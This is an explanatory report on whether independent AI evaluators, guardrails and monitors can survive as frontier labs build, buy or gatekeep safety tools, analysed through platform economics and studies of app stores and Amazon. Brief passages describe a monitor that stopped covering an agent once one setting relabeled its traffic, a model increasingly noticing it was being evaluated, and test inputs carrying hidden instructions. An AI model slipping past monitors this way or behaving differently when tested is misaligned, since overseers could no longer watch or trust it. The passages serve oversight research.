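# Whether independent AI safety tools survive as frontier labs integrate vertically

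## What are independent safety tools, and what does it mean for a lab to integrate vertically?

AI safety tools are software and testing services for checking whether an AI system behaves acceptably and stopping it when it does not. Some come from the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others. The rest come from start-ups that sell testing and filtering software, and from nonprofits, universities and government institutes that examine the labs' models. The labs have been expanding into this outside work by building their own safety tools, buying companies that make them, and deciding which outsiders get to examine what. Economists call a firm's expansion into a neighboring stage of production vertical integration, and they have long documented its effects on smaller firms that build on operating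 systems, app stores and clouds. Whether independent safety tools will survive it depends a good deal on which tools one means and what counts as independent.

### One agent, three tools

Suppose a furniture retailer puts an AI agent on its website to serve customers. An agent is a model connected to other software so that it can act as well as talk. This one looks up orders, reschedules deliveries and issues refunds. The retailer rents the model from the lab that trained it, over an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another), and adds its own standing instructions and a link to its order database.

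Before launch, the retailer wants an *evaluation*, a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Testing software sends the agent several thousand messages. Most are ordinary, but some come from an invented customer who wants a refund for a sofa he never bought, and some carry hidden instructions inside a pasted email. The software then scores the agent's replies and actions. It only needs to send inputs and read outputs, which evaluators call black-box access. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the same input can produce different outputs depending on the model's version, its settings or chance, so the retailer has to test again whenever the lab updates the model.

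A *guardrail* is a filter or rule that works during customers' conversations with the agent, blocking or changing what goes into the model, what comes out, or what the agent does. One filter might remove hidden instructions from incoming messages, another might stop a reply that contains somebody else's address, and a rule might hold any refund above $200 for a member of staff. A guardrail has to sit in the path of the traffic with the power to stop it, and it has to be quick because a customer is waiting. It can run on the retailer's servers, on a vendor's, or inside the lab's platform before the reply leaves.

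A *monitor* examines the system's activity while it runs and flags or stops what looks harmful. Its advantage is that it can connect events that look harmless on their own, such as ten refund claims from ten accounts that share one delivery address. Monitors and guardrails overlap, and vendors often sell them together. A monitor needs logs of conversations and actions, and it works better with the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Labs often hide that text from customers, so the lab's own monitor may have evidence that the retailer's lacks.

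A monitoring system's coverage matters as much as its accuracy. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found in the system Anthropic used to monitor its internal agents. The system covered only traffic labeled as coming from one program, Claude Code. Changing a single setting relabeled an agent's traffic, so the system no longer monitored it.

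The retailer owns most of the data these tools need, so it can share that data with a vendor. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, call this downstream information. It includes logs, complaints, incident records, and how staff and customers use the system. Upstream information covers how the developer built and trained the model, and it stays with the developer. Some questions can be answered only with upstream information. Charnock and colleagues cite a training run of OpenAI's o3 during which the rate at which the model remarked on being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. Someone testing only the finished model could not observe that rise, and would have less reason to question whether the model behaves as well in the store as it does in the test.

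### Two markets

Kalkar and colleagues also describe "two distinct markets" for independent verification organizations, which a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria. One market is the frontier companies, and the other is the far more numerous organizations that use those companies' models. This division is based on whose system is being examined. To judge whether independent tools will survive, it also helps to consider who wants the results.

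In the deployers' market, the company that buys a safety tool is usually the one it protects. If the guardrail is bad, the retailer pays the bogus refunds, so it has a strong reason to prefer a tool that finds real problems, and it can try two vendors side by side. That incentive is weaker if the retailer buys a tool only to satisfy an insurer, since it may then be content with one that produces a certificate. This market could be large. In one survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 91% of North American respondents said their organizations used AI in at least one business function.

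In the market for assessing labs, it is usually the public, a regulator or a lab's customers who want to know whether a model is dangerous, but the lab mostly decides what evaluators examine, who does the testing, who pays and what is published. A lab can still have good reasons to invite outsiders. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists some, including confirming safety claims, adding methodological independence and supplementing the lab's own expertise. But the report recommends such assessments "where appropriate", and the lab judges when that is.

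Law is beginning to create a different kind of demand. From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission third-party compliance audits, though developers will still hire the auditors themselves, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). "Audit" means more than "evaluation" here. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for work that checks a developer's safety claims and measures its systems and practices against standards, with deep access to non-public information.

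The two markets meet where a company builds on a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model too. A similar problem arose when Michigan's auditor general requested data from the state's unemployment insurance agency, which ran an algorithmic system developed by an outside company, FAST Enterprises. Kalkar and colleagues recount that the agency didn't hold the data itself, depended on the developer to produce it, and failed to supply complete, credible data on time. Likewise, the retailer can buy excellent protection against bad refunds and still have to rely on the lab's own claims about the underlying model.

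### Platforms, and how a lab moves in

A *platform owner* is a firm whose product others build on, such as Apple with the iPhone's operating system or a lab with its model. A *complementor* is an outside firm whose product depends on a platform and adds value to it, such as the company that sells the retailer its guardrail. *Multi-homing* means using or serving several platforms at once. A guardrail that works equally well with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google multi-homes, and so does a retailer that can switch between those models. Either arrangement reduces a lab's power over the firm, because the firm doesn't depend on any single lab.

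Outside assessors of labs fit this vocabulary less neatly. An assessor may work with five labs, but only OpenAI can grant access to an unreleased OpenAI model, so working with the other four brings money and experience but doesn't help with that access. A good guardrail also makes the platform owner's model easier to sell, whereas an honest assessor will sometimes publish something that makes it harder to sell. The history of app stores and clouds is therefore a better guide to guardrail vendors than to assessors.

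*Vertical integration* means that a lab takes on work that other companies supplied or could supply. The lab can build a filter or testing suite into the platform it already sells, or it can buy a company, as OpenAI did with Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications. Both routes produce a *first-party tool*, a safety tool supplied by the company whose model it tests, monitors or filters.

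Labs can also affect independent tools by controlling access to their models. A lab decides who may test a model before release, for how many days, at what volume, and with or without the chain of thought. Economists would call this a vertical restraint rather than integration, because the lab doesn't take over anyone's work, but it can determine by itself whether independent tools survive. *Foreclosure* means denying or worsening a rival's access to an input or to customers, and it doesn't require an acquisition. Integration doesn't always lead to foreclosure, either. A retailer with no guardrail is probably better off with the lab's free one, and a lab that ships a filter may leave every competing filter as usable as before.

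### The four parts of independence

The independence of a safety tool or evaluator has several parts: who owns it, who pays for it, who controls its access to the system, and who decides what it publishes. An evaluator can do well on some of these and poorly on others. A lab's internal testing team has better access than any outsider, but the lab owns it. The four outside assessors with which OpenAI made agreements in November 2026 are separate organizations, but generally have less access than an internal team. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

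Access also includes what the lab learns about the evaluator, since a lab that knows the test questions can prepare its model for them. MINT Research describes a pilot by AVERI, an AI auditing organization, in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) covers the access part in most detail. It defines independent evaluators as those who can use their own judgment about methods and findings, and report those findings, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests and have the institutional continuity to keep doing so, two conditions that most definitions leave out. The paper's framework, PAAI, stands for power, access, adequacy and independence. Power consists of design authority, which is control over what to test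 and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs. Access concerns the terms of use, such as duration and renewal. Adequacy concerns whether the work is rigorous enough and suits the setting it claims to describe. Independence is the capacity to choose targets, publish, and continue from one model release to the next without anyone's permission.

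Kenya's AI Safety Institute shows why the two components of power need separating. No lab owns the institute, and in a 2025 joint exercise of the international network of such institutes, its staff built new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and co-authored the report. But according to the published record, the exercise's lead ran Kenya's tasks, and the record shows no right for Kenya to rerun them. It also shows that automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the Kenyan team had worked on Kiswahili. Poverty does not fully explain Kenya's position, since Canada also has no documented record of running models in any of the network's three published exercises. The documents cannot show whether either country wanted to run them.

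Adan and colleagues also coded twelve African evaluation projects. The Uhura team controlled the design of its benchmark, which covers scientific question answering and truthfulness in African languages, but tested OpenAI and Anthropic models over commercial APIs, with free credits from OpenAI. The coders rated its independence "partial". Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours of processor time, paid for by a foundation grant, for a speech-recognition study and got the top rating, "high". No project that controlled only its design was rated above "partial". Twelve cases are too few to show more than a pattern, and Adan and colleagues concede that the result is partly true by definition, since they count the ability to run tests as a component of independence. The Sunbird case still shows that an evaluator does not need much computing power if nobody else can cut off its access.

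### Where the definitions disagree

There is wide agreement that the most obvious ties to a lab compromise an evaluator's independence. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of evaluation groups, sets a minimum standard for outsiders working inside labs: no frontier company should own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings, and the evaluator should keep full editorial control. Anthropic, itself a frontier lab, sets out its own conditions in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Taken literally, the operational condition is demanding, because anyone who tests an unreleased model needs the developer's consent.

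They begin to diverge on payment. Brundage and colleagues agree that fees must not depend on results but think this is not enough, because an auditor may still expect a favorable report to lead to future work or continued access. They want audit firms to avoid relying materially on any one client. Other professions set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier labs to audit. Kalkar and colleagues go further, proposing that companies pay for verification but not choose the verifier. The statutes are vaguer. Illinois calls for auditors who are "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, while California's voluntary scheme calls for expertise, independence and documented methods.

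There is a sharper dispute over evaluators' staff and donors. The AI Evaluator Forum's formal standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations: adequate access, computing power and time, and the evaluator's control over scope, methods and presentation. Evaluators helped write it, including staff at METR, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the Forum's members have close ties to the AI industry through their funders and through staff who move between the two. In a sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman lists conflicts of interest that AEF-1 misses, including recent employment at a lab, a pending job offer, donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and the hope of being invited back. AEF-1 does require evaluators to step aside if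 they or their immediate family hold direct equity in the company under evaluation, but that rule does not cover job offers, which can be worth as much as shares.

Adan and colleagues' PAAI framework codes a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control because no provider can withdraw it during the funded period. But Bak-Coleman considers a grant a tie to the industry if it comes from a foundation whose donor has invested in AI. Both can be right, because a grant already received protects this year's report, while the donor's interests can affect whether there will be another.

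Proposals differ on how much of an evaluation a lab may keep from publication. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), starts from maximum transparency. Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive material and have the evaluator state whether the redactions affect the conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues would send the full report to the company and an oversight body, and give the public a structured statement of scope, result and limitations. All three would let a lab protect trade secrets but not withhold a finding because it is unwelcome.

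### Surviving as a product

Suppose, finally, that a lab buys the company whose testing software the retailer uses. The software keeps its name, gains engineers and users, and still tests rival models. The product has survived and may well be better than before, but the lab now decides which of its own model's weaknesses the tests look for. The retailer may not mind, as long as the software still catches bad refunds and a second vendor's tool can run beside it. Anyone who relied on the software as an outside check on the lab has lost that check. Conversely, an evaluator can stay fully independent and still close for lack of money.

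The question is whether a tool can stay in serious use while the lab whose model it examines has no power to own it, cut off its funding, deny it access or edit what it reports. Counting the companies that survive would not answer this, and deployers' tools and assessors of the labs need separate answers.

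## When does a platform owner gain by displacing the firms that build on it?

Even if the lab behind the furniture retailer's agent had no competitors and could put the retailer's guardrail vendor out of business, it might be better off leaving the vendor alone. A good guardrail makes the model more useful to the retailer, so the lab can charge more for the model. Economists call this the single-monopoly-profit argument because a monopolist can take only one monopoly profit from a chain of products, and taking over a second link doesn't create another.

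*Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies* (Farrell and Weiser, 2003) illustrates the argument with a game console. Customers value the console at $100 when independent studios compete to supply games, but at only $70 when the console maker has a monopoly on games. The monopoly would earn the maker $20 per customer, but the maker would have to cut the console's price by $30 to sell as many as before, leaving it $10 worse off per customer. If the monopoly earned $40 instead, the maker would gain $10 per customer by taking it. Total value would also rise, provided the excluded studios lost less than that $10.

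The economist Farrell and the law professor Weiser call the general principle "internalizing complementary efficiencies". The platform owner profits from whatever arrangement gives its customers the most value, whether that is open competition, licensing a few partners or doing everything itself.

If this argument is right, customers will get good guardrails, but not necessarily from an independent vendor, since the lab may well be the best supplier. Independence matters only to the extent that customers will pay more for a model because someone outside the lab checks it.

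### What integration can improve

The lab might be the better supplier for ordinary reasons. One is that it can remove the double margin, which the economist Augustin Cournot described in 1838. Suppose a model and a guardrail are useful only together, each has a single seller, neither costs anything to produce, and the number of buyers is 12 minus the combined price in dollars. If the two sellers set their prices separately, each charges $4. The pair costs $8, four customers buy it, and the sellers earn $32 between them. A merged company would charge $6, sell to six customers and earn $36. It earns more at a lower price because each separate seller ignored the sales that the other lost because of its markup. A merger brings this gain only if the guardrail vendor charges a markup, which it can't do if, say, ten vendors have already competed the price down to cost.

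Coordination is probably the bigger advantage for safety tools. Changing how two products connect is slow when they belong to different companies. Farrell and Weiser note that Palm launched its handheld organizer as an integrated product and only later decided to separate the software from the hardware. A lab that releases a model trained to operate a web browser can release a filter for browser actions the same day, while an outside vendor has to wait for documentation and then work out what the dangerous actions look like. Joint ownership also removes the risk that a lab will change its terms after a vendor has spent a year adapting its tool to the lab's model.

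In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) weigh these gains against the loss of choice. Their economic model has two periods. At the start, an AI developer sets a license fee and decides how much to disclose about its AI model. Another company, the deployer, adapts the AI model for users and in doing so learns how to adapt it more cheaply. In the second period, a rival AI model arrives. If the developer and the deployer merge, the fee between them disappears, so the deployer does more adaptation and learns more. But the merged company also commits itself to its own AI model, even if the rival would be cheaper to adapt. The merger raises the companies' joint profit, consumers' gains and total welfare when what the deployer learns about one AI model is valuable enough, but it can lower all three when there is little to learn.

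Xu and colleagues are thinking of application companies such as Cursor, a coding tool. For a guardrail vendor, the equivalent question is how much of its knowledge about one model's failures applies to other models. If most of it does, tying the vendor to one lab gains little and may deprive other customers of a useful tool. That loss would be smaller if the lab let the vendor keep supporting rival models.

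### Why an owner might shut out a good product

Farrell and Weiser list eight reasons why a monopolist might close its platform even when an open one would create more value. Some of these reasons are mistakes or failed negotiations, so the owner doesn't always profit from closing it. It can profit when it can't collect the full value of a complementary product through the price of the platform. Regulators limited what AT&T could charge for local telephone service, so the company had a reason to exclude competing equipment makers and rent out its own telephones at inflated rates. Similarly, a cable company might want to block video streaming over its internet service. Streaming makes the service more valuable but undermines the high prices the company charges its keenest viewers for premium channels. The same problem could easily arise in AI, where a lab that sells its model cheaply and charges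 banks heavily for security features might want to block a cheap guardrail that does the same job.

A complement can also threaten the platform. Netscape's web browser made Windows more useful in the 1990s, but Microsoft feared that developers would write programs for the browser instead of for Windows. That would have made it easier for customers to choose another operating system. A guardrail that sits between a customer and several labs' models can pose some of the same threat, because it can make swapping models easy. A lab may therefore have the most reason to displace the vendor that depends least on any one lab.

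A platform owner can also gain by taking over a complement that people use without the platform. Farrell and Weiser imagine a resort hotel that takes over the beach restaurants. Hotel guests will pay less for their rooms if meals are expensive, but day-trippers don't rent rooms, so the hotel keeps whatever it overcharges them. This works only if restaurants have economies of scale, because otherwise new ones would open. Testing software that companies can use on any lab's models is somewhat like those restaurants. A lab that bought it could earn money from customers who never use the lab's own model.

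Sometimes the owner and an inventor fail to agree on terms, and a good product never reaches customers. In other cases, the owner threatens to withhold access unless the inventor licenses the product very cheaply. If the inventor gives in, customers get the product, but other inventors will notice and may be less willing to develop their own. Earlier work by Farrell and Katz supports this conclusion with a formal model. It also covers owners that sell their own complements below cost, which can discourage independent developers even if the owner would have welcomed them. This kind of displacement is hard to see afterwards because the companies were never founded.

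The remaining exceptions result from mistakes and fear of the law. In the early 1980s Apple refused to license its operating system to other computer makers, and lost the chance to become the leading supplier of operating systems. Managers are often reluctant to help outsiders compete with an in-house product, even when the company would profit from doing so.

An owner may also keep a platform closed because courts are harder on firms that close an open platform than on firms that never open one. Suppose a monopoly on complements is worth $10 per customer to the owner, and opening the platform is worth either $6 or $12, with equal odds. The owner's best plan is to open the platform and close it again if opening turns out to be worth $6. If the law forbids closing it again, opening is worth $9 on average, so the owner keeps the platform closed. Fear of precedent can have the same effect. AT&T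 opposed the Hush-A-Phone, a harmless attachment for telephones, perhaps because accepting it would have made other attachments harder to refuse. A lab might deny one evaluator access to the model's chain of thought for the same reason, even if it trusted that evaluator completely.

Farrell and Weiser don't estimate how often any of this happens, but they conclude that the many ways a monopolist can go wrong strengthen the case for competition between platforms. This is somewhat reassuring for AI, where customers can choose among several labs.

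### Owners that compete with their own sellers

Later models study owners that compete with the sellers they host, as Amazon does. *e-Commerce platforms and self-preferencing* (Etro, 2023) sets out when the single-profit result still holds. Suppose several competing sellers can each supply a lamp for $10, and the most profitable retail price is $20. Amazon can charge a 50% commission, which leaves the sellers just covering their costs, or sell the lamp itself. If its own cost is also $10, it earns $10 per lamp either way. It gains by replacing the sellers only if it can supply the lamp for less, and then its customers pay less too.

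The result does not hold when sellers have market power, shoppers are shortsighted, or commissions don't capture the full value of a sale. In *Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?*, Hagiu, Teh and Wright (2022) found that banning an owner from selling in its own marketplace can hurt consumers, even if the owner would otherwise copy sellers' products and steer shoppers toward its own. The main reason is that the owner's product holds down the other sellers' prices. In the cases they considered most realistic, rules against copying and steering worked better than a ban.

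Hagiu and colleagues also identified a motive for steering that could matter for safety tools. Shoppers may discover a product on the marketplace and then buy it elsewhere, so the owner gets no commission. A lab would face the same problem if customers found a guardrail in its catalog and then contracted directly with the vendor.

Other models lead to different conclusions. In Anderson and Bedre-Defolie's *Hybrid Platform Model*, consumers gain from a ban on the owner selling its own products, because an owner with a better product raises the fees it charges everyone else. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Preferencing and Welfare in Hybrid Platforms*, find that a ban on self-preferencing, or favoring one's own products, could help or harm. Self-preferencing lets the owner discourage an excess of sellers, and an owner that can't do it may raise commissions and discourage too many.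 In a survey, Etro is skeptical of bans, but a related paper by Etro discloses consulting work for Amazon, which is a reason to check the survey's assumptions before relying on its conclusion.

How much a platform owner gains by displacing other firms depends a good deal on how it gets paid. According to *Retailer-Led Marketplaces*, a retailer that collects fees on other sellers' sales competes less fiercely with them, since it still profits when it loses a sale. A lab has the same reason to compete less fiercely with an outside safety tool only if it earns usage fees from that tool.

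### Besanson's model of AI inference

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026), a single-author working paper about inference, the running of a trained model to produce answers, centers on the trade-off between fees and competition. In its setup, one provider sells API access to outside developers and also has its own application. The provider chooses a quality of service from 0 to 1 for the developers and another for its own application, covering, for example, speed, reliability, and the amount of text a model can take in. The developers see the terms and decide whether to enter the market. Those that enter then invest in their applications and set prices, and customers choose between them.

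Giving an application better service earns the owner different amounts depending on whose application it is. If it is the owner's, better service attracts customers, and the owner keeps the margin on each one. If it is a rival's, better service persuades more rivals to enter and pay for access, but it also draws customers away from the owner's application. Besanson works out the best level for each and subtracts one from the other. The owner gives its rivals worse service than it gives itself when

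α·m_U·s_U·[(1 − s_U) + s] > p·ρ·η/q_i

The left side is what the owner gains when a quality gap brings customers to its own application. The right side is the access revenue the owner loses when worse service keeps rivals away. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α | share of an application's quality that comes from inference | 0.6 |
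| m_U | owner's margin on each customer of its own application | 1 |
| s_U | market share of the owner's application | 0.3 |
| s | market share of each rival | 0.1 |
| p | price a rival pays for access | 0.1 |
| ρ | probability that a rival enters | 0.8 |
| η | percentage change in rivals' entry when their service quality changes by 1% | 0.49 |
| q_i | service quality that a rival receives | to be found |
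| γ | how steeply the cost of quality rises (needed for the size of the gap) | 0.2 |

This calculation treats market shares as fixed, though in the full model they would move with quality. The owner raises the quality of its own service until the extra margin equals the extra cost, which gives 0.6 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.2 = 0.63. For a rival, the extra access revenue is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.49 / q_i, or 0.0392/q_i. The owner subtracts the margin it loses as customers move to the rival, which is 0.6 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018. Setting the result equal to the extra cost gives 0.0392/q_i − 0.018 = 0.2·q_i, so q_i = 0.40. The condition holds because the left side, 0.144, exceeds the right side, 0.098.

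Most of this gap arises because good service earns the owner more in its own application than in the rival's, not because the owner is trying to hurt the rival. If the owner ignored the customers it wins back when the rival's service gets worse, it would still give the rival only about 0.44. An outsider who measured the gap of 0.23 could not infer sabotage from it.

The gap narrows as η rises and closes when η reaches about 1.13. Besanson uses a baseline of 0.5 for η and tests values from 0.2 to 0.8. At 0.8 the rival in this example would get 0.52, so the gap shrinks considerably over that range but doesn't close.

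Besanson's model assumes a single provider and identical rivals, so η has to represent everything a developer might do with another lab's AI model. The single-provider assumption fits best where a product depends heavily on one AI model's features. Besanson also assumes that rivals pay a flat fee for access. Labs generally charge by use, so a lab that drives customers away from a rival's application also loses some usage revenue. Besanson's model therefore probably overstates a lab's incentive to do so.

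Besanson assigns gaps to real companies, with Google highest at about 0.27, and describes the exercise as a comparative risk mapping, not an estimate. But the 0.27 figure doesn't follow from the paper's own formula. With its inputs for Google (α of 0.8, a margin of 0.4, γ of 1 and 20 rivals), the gap can't exceed about 0.08, whatever Google's market share. As of April 2026, no one had systematically measured such gaps in public data. Developers complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse shortly before Anthropic released its successor. Anthropic denied deliberately moving computing power away from it, and Besanson points out that an ordinary shortage of capacity could look the same from outside. Besanson's model helps identify what matters to a lab's decision, but it is not evidence that any lab discriminates.

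### Guardrails and monitors

A guardrail vendor that uses a lab's model to judge difficult messages can send them to another lab if the first slows down its service. The vendor's η is therefore high, and the lab has little to gain by treating it badly. A monitor that needs one lab's hidden chain of thought has no other supplier. As long as its vendor would rather sell a worse monitor than close, the lab can withhold data without losing much revenue, so η is low. The monitor's quality also depends heavily on that data, so α is high. The low η and high α both increase the lab's incentive to discriminate against the vendor.

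A vendor's position may worsen over time once it has adapted its product to one lab. In a two-period version of Besanson's model, the platform owner treats rivals as well as it treats itself until they have paid to integrate with its platform. It then lowers their quality until they are barely willing to stay.

A lab earns no access fees from a guardrail that runs entirely on the vendor's own servers, so it has no such revenue to lose by treating the guardrail badly. But the lab doesn't control the guardrail's quality either, so it has very little to degrade. A guardrail that works across models is therefore fairly safe from sabotage, but a lab can still undercut it by including a free one with its own model. Besanson's formula doesn't capture this, because a free tool has no margin of its own and the left side of the formula falls to zero. The lab would recover the cost through the price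 of the model or through the customers it keeps.

### Withholding the strongest model

A lab can also give everyone the same service on its public models and reserve its strongest model for a few. Besanson calls this tier-based access discrimination and describes it with two numbers. The tier gap, τ, is the public model's shortfall in capability as a fraction of the restricted model's capability. Partner exclusivity, κ, is the share of paying customers who can't use the restricted model. The lab's gain from foreclosure rises with either number, as long as the other is above zero.

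In April 2026 Anthropic sold Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone but limited Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model with unusual hacking ability, to about a dozen partners in Project Glasswing. For cybersecurity, Besanson puts τ between 0.25 and 0.40 and κ at about 0.95, though κ would be closer to 1 with a dozen partners among more than 300,000 business customers. Their product is above 0.2, the level at which Besanson proposes that regulators take an interest. Such figures go out of date quickly, and in June 2026 Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

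Restricting a dangerous model can be good for society even if it also benefits the lab commercially. Besanson would presume a restriction legitimate if the lab publishes its reasons, gives access to everyone with a comparable legitimate need, including competitors, and states the conditions for wider release. Besanson judges that Project Glasswing met those conditions.

Restricting access to a model threatens outside safety tools more than most products. An evaluator without access to the restricted model can't test it, and a vendor that builds its monitor on the public model may have to compete with a lab that builds one on the better model. The lab justifies the restriction by saying the model is dangerous, which outsiders can't easily check without access. Besanson argues that the lab's advantage lasts as long as it withholds the model, but that follows only if no other lab releases a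 comparable one.

### When the product is bad news

These models generally assume that customers want the outside product, but an evaluator's report may give customers a reason to avoid the platform. Besanson's formula leaves out the harm to the lab from a damaging publication, which is likely to grow with the quality of access because a better-equipped evaluator finds more. If a lab doesn't sell evaluations, it has no margin to protect, so m_U is zero and the formula implies that the lab has no reason to restrict an evaluator's access, even though a lab that expects an embarrassing result clearly has one.

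The formula also leaves out what a lab gains from credible approval. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a favorable report from a trusted evaluator would bring the lab $50 million in extra business, a damaging one would cost it $150 million, and the lab puts the chance of a damaging report at 20%. Inviting the evaluator and letting it publish is then worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 150 = $10 million. At a 25% chance the gain disappears, so the labs with the most worrying models have the least reason to invite an evaluator.

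The lab would expect to gain even more, $40 million, if it could invite the evaluator and suppress a bad report without customers knowing that it had this power. If they knew, the evaluator's approval would be worth much less to them. So a lab profits most when customers wrongly believe that its evaluator is independent.

Still, customers should value an evaluation more when the lab does not control the evaluator, just as they valued the game console more when its maker did not control the games. A lab that is confident in its model has a commercial reason to promise that evaluators will stay independent and be free to publish. But this reason is strongest before the test, and after a bad result the lab gains by breaking the promise.

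Farrell and Weiser describe a similar problem among platform owners that struggle to convince developers they will get fair treatment. AT&T spun off its equipment business, Lucent, perhaps to reassure equipment customers that competed with other parts of AT&T. A lab can't spin off the model that an evaluator wants to test, but it can give up particular powers, such as the right to edit the evaluator's report. Outsiders then need a way to notice if the lab takes those powers back.

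Customers could put pressure on labs by treating silence as bad news. If every lab with a clean result publishes it, a lab that publishes nothing probably has something to hide. But this works only if customers know a test was possible and care about the answer. The retailer cares about bogus refunds, but it has much less reason to pay extra for evidence that the model won't help somebody build a weapon, since the harm would fall mostly on other people. For that kind of evaluation, the $50 million gain could shrink to almost nothing, while a damaging report could still bring expensive attention from regulators and the press.

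Confidential testing avoids most of this conflict because the lab can fix a flaw before anyone else hears of it. Labs will want that service whether or not they tolerate public criticism. But if only the lab sees the results, the tester's independence doesn't make the report more credible to customers, so an outsider has to offer better skills or a fresh view. A lab can therefore bring confidential testing in-house without losing the public credibility an outside evaluator can provide.

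## What happened to app developers and marketplace sellers when the platform owner entered?

Economic theory gives a platform owner reasons both to leave outside firms alone and to push them out. Researchers who studied Amazon's marketplace, Facebook, and the Apple and Google app stores generally didn't find that outside products disappeared in large numbers in the months after the owner entered. They more often found changes in investment, prices and the number of newcomers, though the direction of these changes often differed between studies.

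### Which products Amazon chose

Amazon can see how well outside sellers' products do before deciding what to stock itself. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, recorded 163,853 products that only outside sellers offered in June 2013 and checked them again ten months later. Amazon had begun selling 4,852 of them, or 3%.

Amazon mostly chose products that were already doing well. The odds of entry were 25% higher for products with an average rating above four stars than for unrated products, and they also rose with price and sales. Doubling the number of sellers raised the odds by 22%, so competition didn't deter Amazon. But Amazon tended to avoid products whose sellers answered a lot of customers' questions. Each additional answer per month lowered the odds by about 10%. Amazon may not have wanted to do that work itself, or it may have wanted the sellers to keep doing it,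 and Zhu and Liu couldn't tell which. For either reason, a lab might not want to copy a guardrail that needs weeks of adjustment for each customer.

To measure the effects of entry, Zhu and Liu matched each product that Amazon had entered with a similar one that it hadn't. Prices were about the same, but shipping was $1.84 cheaper on average where Amazon had entered. Those products also sold better. Their sales rank was 57% lower, which is like moving from 10,000th place to 4,300th. The rank counts everyone's sales, including Amazon's, so it doesn't show whether the original sellers benefited. They were 6 percentage points more likely to have dropped the product than sellers of the matched products, over 40% of whom had also dropped theirs.

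The effect on the sellers' wider business was larger. Zhu and Liu compared 954 sellers that Amazon had begun competing with on at least one product with 1,527 that it hadn't. The affected sellers cut the number of products they offered on Amazon by 24.1% relative to the others. They became slightly less likely to use Amazon's warehouses and delivery service, and they barely changed their prices.

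Zhu and Liu's software checked only 0.5% of the products in each category, so some of the sellers counted as unaffected had probably faced Amazon on other products, and the true effect could be larger than estimated. The data also don't show whether a seller gave up or moved its business to eBay.

Zhu and Liu contrast Amazon with Intel, which tried to avoid competing with companies that had to spend heavily on products designed around its chips. Amazon's sellers usually needed little more than an account and a product page, so Amazon had less reason to worry about discouraging them. A vendor that adapts its monitor to one lab's model looks more like Intel's partners, and a lab that wants such monitors to exist has a reason not to compete with them.

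### Android developers who expected Google

Outside firms may react before the platform owner enters their market. In *Threat of platform‐owner entry and complementor responses*, Wen and Zhu (2019) studied Android developers, treating Apple's entry into a market on the iPhone as a sign that Google might soon enter the same market on Android. Across three such episodes, threatened developers did less to improve the affected apps and charged more for them. They put more work into new apps and into existing ones that Google didn't threaten.

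This was a loss for users of the threatened apps, while developers partly shifted their effort to other work. Wen and Zhu note that the new work may have been less lucrative, but that the threat may also have prevented some wasted effort on redundant apps.

Apple's behavior is an imperfect proxy for the threat of Google's entry. When Apple adds a feature to the iPhone, Android developers learn that people want it, and so may change their plans or prices even if they don't fear that Google will add it too.

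### Google Photos and Instagram

An actual entry by Google had the opposite effect on innovation. In 2015, the company released Google Photos, an app for organizing, editing and sharing pictures. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Foerderer, Kude and colleagues, 2018) considers two reasons why this might lead other developers to improve their photography apps. They might try to keep up with a strong new rival. Or Google's launch might attract more people to photography apps, which would bring other developers more customers and feedback.

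Using data on 6,620 apps, Foerderer and colleagues estimated that Google's entry with Google Photos made major updates to photography apps 9.6% more likely, compared with similar apps that the entry didn't affect. The evidence favored the attention explanation over the racing explanation, and the effect was stronger for larger developers with more diverse products. However, updates don't measure income, and developers might update an app because it is gaining users or because it is losing them. The study also covers only one case, which was well publicized.

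Facebook's purchase of Instagram is a closer parallel to a lab buying a safety tool. Facebook bought the photo-sharing app in 2012 and connected it more tightly to its own network than it did rival apps. Li and Agarwal (2017), in *Platform Integration and Demand Spillovers in Complementary Markets*, found that people then used Instagram much more for sharing photos on Facebook. Many of the new users had not used a photo-sharing app before. Large outside apps gained from the growing interest, but small ones lost users.

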